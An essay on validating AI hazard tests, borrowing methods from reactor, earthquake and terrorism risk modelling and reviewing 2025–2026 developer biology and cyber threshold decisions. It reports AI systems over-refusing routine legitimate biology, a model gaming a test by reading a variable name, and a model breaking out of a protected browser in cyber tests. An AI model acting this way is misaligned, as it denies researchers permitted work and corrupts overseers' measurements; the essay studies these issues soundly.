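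In 2024, for example, a failed part left an emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania out of action for 96 days, according to the NRC. At the imaginary plant above, losing one generator would leave a single machine that fails one time in 50. The yearly frequency of core damage would rise from 0.000007 to $0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$. Over 96 days, the added probability would be

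$$(0.0001 - 0.000007) \times \frac{96}{365} \approx 0.000024,$$

about 24 times the threshold. Real plants have more backup, so this is not the score for Susquehanna.

Precursors add many informative events to a record with almost no accidents. They also allow a rough check on the scores. If the scores are right, about one in ten events with a 10% score should end in core damage. But the NRC calculates the scores with the same kind of model it wants to check. If that model omits a route to an accident, an event on that route may get a low score.

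Comparing the predicted number of accidents with the actual number tests the whole model. Recent assessments of 61 American reactors predict between 4 and 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), with an average of about 50. American light-water reactors, the standard type, have had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the average rate, the expected number is 0.19 and the chance of at least one accident is $1 - e^{-0.19}$, or 17%, so one accident is compatible with the models.

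The worldwide record fits them less well. Siu and colleagues cite one count of six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, including three at Fukushima in 2011. Those three had a common cause, so it is safer to count them as one, which leaves four. At 50 accidents per million reactor-years, the expected number would be 0.77, and the chance of four or more would be 0.8%.

Siu and colleagues object that this comparison treats all reactors as interchangeable, although Chernobyl differed greatly from an American plant and American plants have improved since Three Mile Island. The objection is reasonable, but if every accident leads to repairs that make it irrelevant to future predictions, then no accident can count against the model. The model's defenders therefore need separate evidence that the repairs worked. Rose and Sweeting looked for such evidence in the record of past core-melt accidents and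 estimated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years. They found little or no sign of learning, depending on which database they used.

Disagreement about the total matters less when a regulator wants to compare two options. The NRC often calculates how much a proposed change to a plant would alter the frequency of core damage. Most errors in the model affect both the before and after estimates in the same way, so the difference between them is more reliable than either estimate. Evaluators could similarly estimate the risk from the same people with and without an AI model, as Righetti did.

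They could also borrow the separate testing of parts, because harmless laboratory work lets them measure how often people complete each step. Multiplying the results would be risky, however. Suppose that half of novices are careful and complete each of four steps 90% of the time, while the rest manage each step only 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying four of those gives 6%. The true share who finish all four steps is

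$$\frac{0.9^4 + 0.1^4}{2} = 33\%.$$

Shared skill makes successes at several steps of an attack occur together, just as a shared fault in a reactor makes several backups fail together. An analyst who ignores this correlation underestimates the danger fivefold. A trial that follows the same people through every step would avoid this mistake.

### Earthquakes, many sites and old rocks

Seismologists estimate exceedance probability, the chance that shaking at a site will go above a stated level within a stated time. Building codes in many countries use the level with a 10% chance of exceedance in 50 years. If strong shaking occurs at a constant average rate $\lambda$, then

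$$0.10 = 1 - e^{-50\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.90}{50} = 0.0021 \text{ a year},$$

or once in about 475 years. Nobody can check that by watching one building for 50 years.

Watching many buildings is far more informative. Among 200 distant sites, about 20 should exceed their predicted level in 50 years. If the sites were independent, the number would nearly always fall between 12 and 28, so a count of 60 would show that the map was badly wrong. But one earthquake can shake a whole region. If the sites formed ten independent groups of 20, and all the sites in a group always shook together, they would provide only as much information as ten independent sites. A count of 60 would then mean that three groups had been hit, and the chance of three or more is 7%.

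Seismologists also try to prevent anyone from adjusting a forecast after seeing the result. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability runs testing centres that receive forecasts, or the software that produces them, before the test period begins. An earlier experiment in California set the pattern. Competing teams divided the region into 7,682 cells and stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more they expected in each between 2006 and 2010. A forecast that expected $\lambda_i$ earthquakes in cell $i$, where $n_i$ occurred, receives the score

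$$\sum_i \left(n_i \ln \lambda_i - \lambda_i - \ln n_i!\right).$$

The first term rewards a team for expecting earthquakes where they happened, and the second penalises it for expecting them everywhere.

Thirty-one earthquakes occurred, in 22 of the cells. Many were connected with one large earthquake just across the Mexican border, so they were not independent. The best forecast, by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, was based on where smaller earthquakes had happened before. The experiment produced a result within five years because it used moderate earthquakes, most of which do little damage. Extending that result to catastrophic earthquakes depends on the well-established pattern that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, and on an assumption about the largest earthquake a fault can produce.

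To check hazard estimates over longer periods, geologists use boulders that balance on narrow bases and would topple in strong shaking. James Brune of the University of Nevada and other researchers have estimated how much shaking such boulders could survive and how long they have stood in that position. Suppose a hazard map predicts shaking strong enough to topple a boulder once every 1,000 years on average, but the boulder has balanced there for 10,000 years. If the map were right, the chance of the boulder surviving that long would be $e^{-10}$, or less than one in 20,000, so the map probably overestimates the hazard. If the boulder had become unstable only 500 years ago, the chance would be 61%, and its survival would be weak evidence against the map.

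Balanced rocks show that the absence of an event can be strong evidence if the observation period is long compared with the predicted interval between events. Two years is still far too short to test most forecasts of an AI-enabled attack this way.

The 2011 Tohoku earthquake had a magnitude of about 9, far larger than Japan's national hazard maps anticipated for that coast. The mapmakers had divided the offshore fault into segments and had not expected so many to break together. Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued that every Japanese earthquake since 1979 with ten or more deaths had struck an area with a relatively low rating. He wanted the government to abandon the maps and treat all of Japan as at risk. Defenders of the maps replied that earthquakes can still happen where their probability is low, and that a single earthquake can't refute a map of probabilities.

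Brooks, Stein and Spencer later tested the maps against 510 years of Japanese shaking records. The official maps were less accurate at predicting the share of sites where shaking would exceed the mapped level than maps that gave every site the same hazard or maps with randomly shuffled hazards. However, their predicted shaking levels were closer to the strongest observed shaking than those of either alternative. The maps were therefore useful for predicting where shaking would be strong, but not how often it would exceed the stated levels. An AI test could have the same mixed result if it ranked models correctly but gave inaccurate estimates of how much they increase the risk, so evaluators should choose a measure that suits their purpose before they see the data.

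### The price of an attack

Terrorism insurers face an adversary who chooses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and companies began building terrorism models soon afterwards. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, compare the three main commercial ones. Each combines a list of targets, a list of attack types, the probability of each combination and an estimate of the damage. The expected yearly loss is

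$$\sum_s p_s L_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the yearly probability of attack scenario $s$ and $L_s$ is the loss if it happens.

The two terms are supported by very different evidence. A building responds to a blast in much the same way no matter who set off the bomb, so engineers can test a damage model with experiments and past explosions. Two of the three commercial models adjust damage for a building's height and construction, and the third, Sunstone, uses simple rings around the explosion.

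The probabilities depend much more on judgement. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which makes the most widely used model, asks experts twice a year about terrorists' intentions and abilities (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007, *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*). Sunstone starts with past attacks and gives recent ones more weight, with 0.65 for an attack in the last five years and 0.02 for one more than 25 years ago. Its makers then adjust each frequency by up to 20% based on their own judgement. This procedure is easy to repeat, but nothing shows that 0.65 is the right weight. The record of past attacks also leaves out many plots that police stopped.

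Mitchell and Silke found that the models differ enough to give the same buildings different expected losses and therefore different insurance prices. They could find no good justification for the sizes of biological attacks that the models assume. They had not run all three models on a standard set of buildings or compared the results with actual losses, and they list both as future work. The models had therefore been in commercial use for about 20 years without a published test of this kind. Mitchell and Silke speculate that insurers found the results good enough because they knew little about terrorism and had seen few large losses since 2001.

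RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security develop models of particular attacks and, until those were reliable, use population weighted by density as a simple indicator of risk. It also called for estimates that would hold up under several different assumptions about terrorists.

LaTourrette and Willis showed how to use an uncertain probability when they assessed a proposal to require stricter travel documents at US land borders. Nobody knew how many attacks the rule would prevent, so they calculated how much it would have to reduce the expected loss from terrorism to justify its cost. If the rule costs $C$ a year and the expected yearly loss is $L$, the reduction has to be at least $C/L$. With the standard RMS estimate of $L$, the required reduction was 7% to 13%, depending on the value given to deaths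 and injuries. It would be 14% to 26% if the true risk were half as large, and 3.5% to 6.6% if it were twice as large.

Officials can use this break-even analysis to see whether their decision depends on the uncertain figure, but not to determine whether the rule would achieve any of those reductions. LaTourrette and Willis also warn that a model built for insurers omits government property, harm to bystanders and wider economic losses. RMS had helped to found the RAND centre that produced their work, which is a reason to want evaluations by researchers with no link to the company.

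The US government backs the terrorism insurance market because one attack could bankrupt insurers, and because insurers don't trust their estimates of how likely an attack is. Car insurers can survive errors about individual drivers because these average out over thousands of policies, but a huge attack would bring thousands of claims at once. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, the government agreed to share extreme losses. RMS argued that this protected the industry's solvency and allowed a private market to function (Insurance Journal, 2005). Woo, RMS's catastrophe expert, told Congress that ambiguity in measuring the risk made insurers reluctant to offer cover (*A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, 2005). Britain had faced the same problem in 1992, when reinsurers withdrew after an IRA bomb in London and the government took on most of the risk above what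 premiums could pay.

Insurers could use unvalidated models to set prices partly because somebody else would pay for the largest errors. Similarly, if an AI developer relies on an unvalidated hazard test, the public would bear the harm from the largest errors, but without having agreed to do so.

### When the attacker is a roll of the dice

DHS completed its first assessment of bioterrorism in 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using an event tree that ran from a terrorist's decision to attack to the consequences. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities, including the chance that terrorists would choose a given target or agent. DHS then asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the assessment.

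The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed DHS's 2006 assessment and found mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and models far more detailed than the data could support. Five members of the review committee explained its main objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), which was that DHS had treated terrorists' choices like earthquakes or equipment failures. A terrorist who sees that one target is well defended can choose another, so the committee wanted DHS to calculate the attacker's best choice from the attacker's aims and the existing defences. The committee concluded that DHS should not base later assessments on the 2006 one.

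An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack by route A would kill 100 people on average and one by route B would kill 70. Experts expect terrorists to choose A 80% of the time. A new defence reduces the deaths from A to 10. With fixed probabilities, expected deaths per attack fall from

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 70 = 94 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 70 = 22,$$

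a reduction of 77%. But an attacker who always picks the deadliest route would have used A before the defence and would use B after it. Deaths would fall from 100 to 70, or only 30%.

Parnell and colleagues also argue that the DHS method would have made the 2001 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied a small chance of choosing those targets by a small chance of choosing airliners as weapons. This argument is less convincing because a complete event tree adds up the risks of thousands of different attacks, so the total can be large even though any precisely described attack is unlikely. The method goes wrong if it omits the attack altogether or assumes that terrorists' choices stay the same when defences change.

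DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism in a response to a draft of the review. It said intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when giving their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternative assumed that attackers always knew which option would cause the most harm, when even the government could not always predict that. A better model would use the harm that attackers expect. DHS added that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and that it had not affected the results.

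An expert estimating the probability of an attack can allow for an intelligent attacker, but must redo the estimate whenever defences change. A model of the attacker's choices can update the probability automatically, but it requires facts about what the attacker wants and believes that may be unavailable. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This shows that the ranking didn't depend much on the method, but not that it matched terrorists' own priorities.

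### What AI hazard tests could borrow

Nuclear and earthquake models have advantages that terrorism models lack, and AI-enabled biological attacks resemble terrorism more closely.

| | Reactor accidents | Earthquake shaking | Terrorist attacks | AI-enabled biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | Thousands of reactor-years, though plants differ | Many sites over centuries, though one earthquake affects many sites | Few very large attacks | No completed attacks |
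| Stable mechanism | Mostly, with gradual changes to plants | Yes | Yes for blast damage, no for attackers' choices | Yes for biology, no for AI models or attackers' choices |
| Adaptive adversary | No, except for sabotage, which most assessments leave out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Precursor data | Many near-accidents, which the NRC scores | Frequent smaller earthquakes | Failed and foiled plots, some of them secret | Patchy records of misuse, with no agreed way to score them |

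Registered forecasts would be the easiest technique to copy. Before a laboratory trial, developers and outside researchers could give an independent body their predictions of how many people using each model would complete each step. That body could then score the predictions with the formula seismologists use. A trial that ends with nine complete successes provides little information about the final step, but it may record hundreds of successes and failures on earlier steps. One person's results on different steps are related, like those from sites shaken by the same earthquake, so evaluators would have to count people rather than steps when judging how much evidence they have.

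Pooling trials from several laboratories would provide enough results to check whether forecasters were well calibrated about laboratory work, but that record would not show how well they predict terrorists' motives.

Precursor analysis is harder to adopt. Records of AI misuse could supply the events, but researchers would also need a way to score them. The NRC can score a broken generator because it has a detailed model of everything else that must fail before the core is damaged. Biosecurity researchers would need a similar threat model, with a probability for each remaining step, and would have to set the scoring rules before looking at new cases. Even a rough scale would help. For instance, a request for help with a failed experiment would score higher if the user already had working materials than if the user had only a written plan.

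The scores would still be harder to interpret than the NRC's. Fewer faulty generators usually means that plants are maintaining them better, but suspicious requests may fall only because users have moved to another model. The NRC can also publish what it learns without making generators fail more often, whereas a detailed account of a near-miss could help the next attacker.

The analogy holds best for what happens after an attacker has chosen an AI model and a route. A lab mistake affects cells in the same way whether a volunteer or a terrorist makes it. Trials can therefore provide success rates for some steps, much as maintenance records do for pumps, although evaluators would need to repeat the trials as AI models improve. Trials can't show how often attackers would choose a given model or route, because attackers will change both when safeguards change.

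For those choices, evaluators could calculate a safeguard's effect twice, once assuming that attackers keep using their current models and once assuming that they switch to the most capable model still available to them. In the invented example, the defence prevented 77% of deaths under one assumption and 30% under the other. If break-even analysis showed that the defence was worth its cost if it prevented 20% of deaths, officials could adopt it without settling how clever the attackers are. If it had to prevent 50%, they would need to find out how easily attackers could switch.

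## Must a test be validated before it governs the release of a model?

Developers already choose safeguards based on hazard proxies that nobody has fully validated. Some researchers think a test should be validated before any rule depends on it. Others reply that the evidence needed to validate it might not exist until an attack happens.

### The case for evidence first

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, advises against "relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor". It recommends focusing instead on threat models that cover the whole route to an attack and on AI models built specifically for biology.

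Peppin and colleagues criticize a rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The order required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The rule therefore used computing power as a hazard proxy. They object that small models sometimes match larger ones, and that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by changing the mix of training data.

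A poor test can do harm. SecureBio worries that once a rule rewards low scores, a company could suppress a model's results while the capability kept growing. The public would then be less safe than with no test, because officials would believe they had checked for that capability.

The paper's evidence is dated. It drew on four studies, three of which used the same contractor, and found that the language models of 2024 added little to what was already on the internet. Models have since outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions, and some planning trials have found uplift. But the paper's advice about what to mandate did not depend on those models being harmless, and Peppin and colleagues say that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

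### The case for acting early

SecureBio argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. Unlike an unnecessary safeguard, an epidemic can't be reversed. SecureBio suggests that drug regulators can wait for strong evidence because the harm from their mistakes is limited.

Waiting for validation is also hard because large laboratory trials can't keep up with new releases. A rule that applied only to models that had been through such a trial would rarely apply to a current model. SecureBio accuses people who dismiss tests entirely of demanding evidence that the field can't produce at this pace. Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of the problem and kept using risk assessments whose overall risk estimates nobody could confirm.

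This is a good argument for some caution, but it doesn't establish how much. An intermediate position is to let an unvalidated test trigger measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and to ask for stronger evidence before taking burdensome or permanent ones.

That position depends on the difference between a test being valid for a use and a claim being true about the world. An airport metal detector's alarm is a good reason to check someone's pockets but not to arrest them, because almost everyone who sets it off is harmless. Similarly, a high virology score might justify filtering some requests without supporting any estimate of how likely an attack is. Conversely, even if today's models are dangerous, a test that all of them pass doesn't help anyone decide which to restrict.

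### How developers decided in 2025

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic deployed under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the extra protection, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported, but had not determined that it did.

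Anthropic's policy at the time applied the stricter standard to any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so uncertainty was enough to require it. The measures included filters aimed at a narrow class of weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further testing cleared the model.

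OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classified the new product as "High" in biology. That level is defined by meaningful help to novices in creating severe biological harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" of such help. The system did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting and scored below the median scientist on a test about faulty protocols. Seven outside experts thought it could help graduate students considerably, but it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's main reason for the classification was that its previous models had been close to the threshold, and a series of small gains might push a model over it even if no single gain looked important.

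Both decisions fit the intermediate position fairly well. The evidence was weak, but the companies could relax the safeguards later.

### The 2026 biology decisions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the basis for a more recent "High" classification. OpenAI assumes that learning laboratory skills is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, and uses four written tests of those skills.

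| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above the cut-off on three tests, but on the third only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. OpenAI suspects that the last two of these tests are saturated and may retire them, which would leave one result above its cut-off and one below.

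The cut-offs are based on human experts' scores on the same questions. A model that reaches them beats most scientists in an exam, but nobody has shown that risk rises sharply at that point. OpenAI calls the classification precautionary and says that laboratory trials may change it.

OpenAI's next level, "Critical", covers models that can help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process alone. Astra missed the cut-offs on all four current tests, which ask for predictions about proteins and viruses. Three of the tests use unpublished laboratory results, so the model can't look up the answers. OpenAI argues that one of the tasks is easier than open-ended design, so a low score may be a sign that the model can't do open-ended design either. But it says the cut-offs for the three tests with unpublished results were difficult to set, and it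 relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set them.

OpenAI also retired two older tests that it had been using to help judge whether models were "Critical", and explained their flaws. In one, some versions of the model worked out from a variable's name that only one of five candidates was correct. The other graded designs against another AI model's predictions, so a high score might only show that Astra had learned to copy that model's errors.

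Anthropic also has two biological thresholds. The lower, CB-1, concerns helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with its existing biological safeguards.

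An outside review by MCNAIR found that the September verdict depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. The model had not shown good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

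The decisions about the higher thresholds deserve more scrutiny than the "High" classifications, because an error in them leaves a dangerous model with too little protection. These decisions rest on what models failed to do, and test results put only a lower bound on ability. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, uncertainty was a reason for stricter protection. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 to put less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so decisions from different months may not all be based on the same standard.

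An overall assessment can use more evidence than a single cut-off. It also gives a developer more freedom to reach the answer it wants, which makes outside review more important.

### A shorter inference in cyber

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold. That threshold concerns the ability, without human guidance, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or to carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

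Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected it remembered some of them from training. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from recently disclosed flaws. The model did well on that too, and used two flaws nobody had known about. In specialists' tests, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Here the evaluators watched the model do much of what the threshold describes. They still had to judge whether a few targets could represent "many", and the tests can't show how often criminals would succeed. But they had to infer far less than evaluators do in biology, where written answers substitute for laboratory work. AISI later found that Astra could break into AISI's hardest simulated network, which is consistent with what the evaluators saw.

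Where the evidence was stronger, OpenAI took more burdensome measures. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first let only a small group of testers use its advanced cyber functions. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work on defending computers.

### When does an unproven test justify a safeguard?

Suppose a safeguard costs $C$ a year and averts a share $e$ of the expected yearly loss $L$ that a model would cause if the proxy is right. If the proxy is wrong, assume that the safeguard averts nothing. With a probability $q$ that the proxy is right, the safeguard pays for itself when

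$$q \times e \times L > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

Take a cost of $1 billion and an effect of one half. Both are assumptions for illustration, since nobody has measured either. Let the expected loss be $100 billion, a figure that would have to come from an expert risk model such as GovAI's. The safeguard then pays if

$$q > \frac{1}{0.5 \times 100} = 2\%.$$

Someone who thinks the proxy is probably worthless should still support the safeguard if they see more than a 1 in 50 chance that the proxy is right. But this threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. The table gives the lowest probability at which a $1 billion safeguard breaks even.

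| Expected yearly loss if the proxy is right | Safeguard averts half | Safeguard averts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 100% |
| $1 billion | Never | Never |

Someone unsure of the size of the loss should use the probability-weighted average. If there is a 90% chance that the loss would be $1 billion and a 10% chance that it would be $100 billion, the average is $10.9 billion and the break-even probability is 18%. Nearly all of the safeguard's expected benefit comes from the $100 billion figure. Evidence ruling out that figure would make the safeguard a waste of money, while evidence confirming it would bring the break-even probability back to 2%.

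The same arithmetic can show how much validation is worth. If the loss is again $100 billion and $q$ is 10%, the safeguard is worth $5 billion a year and costs $1 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion. A study that settled whether the proxy was right would save the $1 billion in the 90% of cases where it was wrong, so the study would be worth $0.9 billion a year. That is far more than the $1.9 million cost of the Cambridge trial, although no single trial could settle the matter. But a government that went without the safeguard for a year while it waited for the study would give up the $4 billion. With these numbers, it should adopt the safeguard while it pays for the study.

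### What refusals cost

The $1 billion has to include research that doesn't happen. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measured how often AI systems refuse legitimate biology. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that resembled real research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

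Systems that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. LatchBio blames filters that react to the wording of a request. The routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones had no obvious warning words. With GPT-5.5, an automatic filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

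The comparison deliberately leaves out people who ask openly for something dangerous, which puts the filters at a disadvantage. LatchBio worked on it with bioengineers who find refusals frustrating, and refusal rates don't show how much research anyone abandoned. Even so, the results cast doubt on both assumptions in the calculation. If refusals delayed vaccines and other research worth $5 billion a year, the safeguard's total cost would be $6 billion, and the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 12%. If careful attackers could also phrase their requests to get past the filter, so that it averted only a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability would rise to 60%.

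These are mainly faults of the filter, not of the test that led a developer to install it. A filter that judged requests better would refuse fewer legitimate ones, even if no one learned more about the test. A developer can also give different users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological and cyber safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. That should spare many biologists the refusals, though a small laboratory may find the application harder to complete.

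### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, even if the release was a mistake. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can reassure the public about misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. They say open weights remove much of this advantage, because attackers can retrain the model and experiment on it as freely as evaluators can.

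An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $3 billion a year, but there is a 2% chance that the proxy is right, in which case the model would also cause an expected loss of $100 billion a year. The overall expected loss is therefore $2 billion a year. A one-year study would settle whether the proxy is right, and the model would be useful for ten years.

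- If the developer publishes the weights now, the expected gain over ten years is $10 \times (3 - 2) = 10$, or $10 billion.
- If it waits for the study and publishes only if the proxy is wrong, the gain is $0.98 \times 9 \times 3 = 26.5$, or $26.5 billion.
- If it offers the model through its own servers now, and withdraws it should the proxy prove right, the gain is $1 + 26.5 = 27.5$, or $27.5 billion.

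A 2% chance that the test is right justifies delaying a release that the developer can't reverse, but not stopping one that it can. The case for delay is weaker if a validation study is unlikely to show whether the test is right, or if an equally capable open model is already available, because releasing another would add little risk.

### Can precaution justify anything?

The formula's weakness is that anyone can use it to defend almost any rule by imagining a larger catastrophe. If the expected loss is $10 trillion a year, for example, the safeguard is worth its cost at a probability of 0.02%. Opponents can also use the formula to argue against a rule, by imagining that it blocks the research that would have stopped the next natural pandemic.

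Tying the loss to a published risk model would help, because critics could then challenge each input. Comparing several safeguards would also help, since a cheaper one might avert nearly as much of the loss. A precautionary measure should also come with a stated result that would end it. Otherwise it could stay in place forever, because no test can prove that a model lacks an ability.

The same limit makes it unreasonable to demand proof that a model is safe. A developer can only show that a specified amount of uplift is unlikely. The Cambridge participants without AI had a success rate of 6.6%. By the power formula for such trials, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would need about 317 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part in Cambridge. Even at four times the cost of the Cambridge study, it would come to less than $8 million, which a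 large developer can afford, though it would cover only one kind of user and one set of tasks.

It makes sense to place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the step that is harder to undo. A developer that wants to publish weights or drop a safeguard should supply the evidence, especially because it controls access to the unprotected model. A government that wants to impose a burdensome permanent restriction should show that the restriction would work. For a filter that a company can adjust within days, a plausible test and a review date may be enough.

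### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act sets no passing score and does not require developers to show that their tests predict harm.

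The US government has also intervened in specific releases. At its request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page, reports that access to those two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive.

The EU AI Act regulates testing in more detail. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a threshold that is itself an unvalidated proxy. Providers of such models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", document attempts to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those they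 must always consider. It lets them define their own risk levels but requires a safety margin.

The code also calls for external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test. A provider can check this against real software in cyber, as OpenAI did with Astra, but only against harmless laboratory work in biology.
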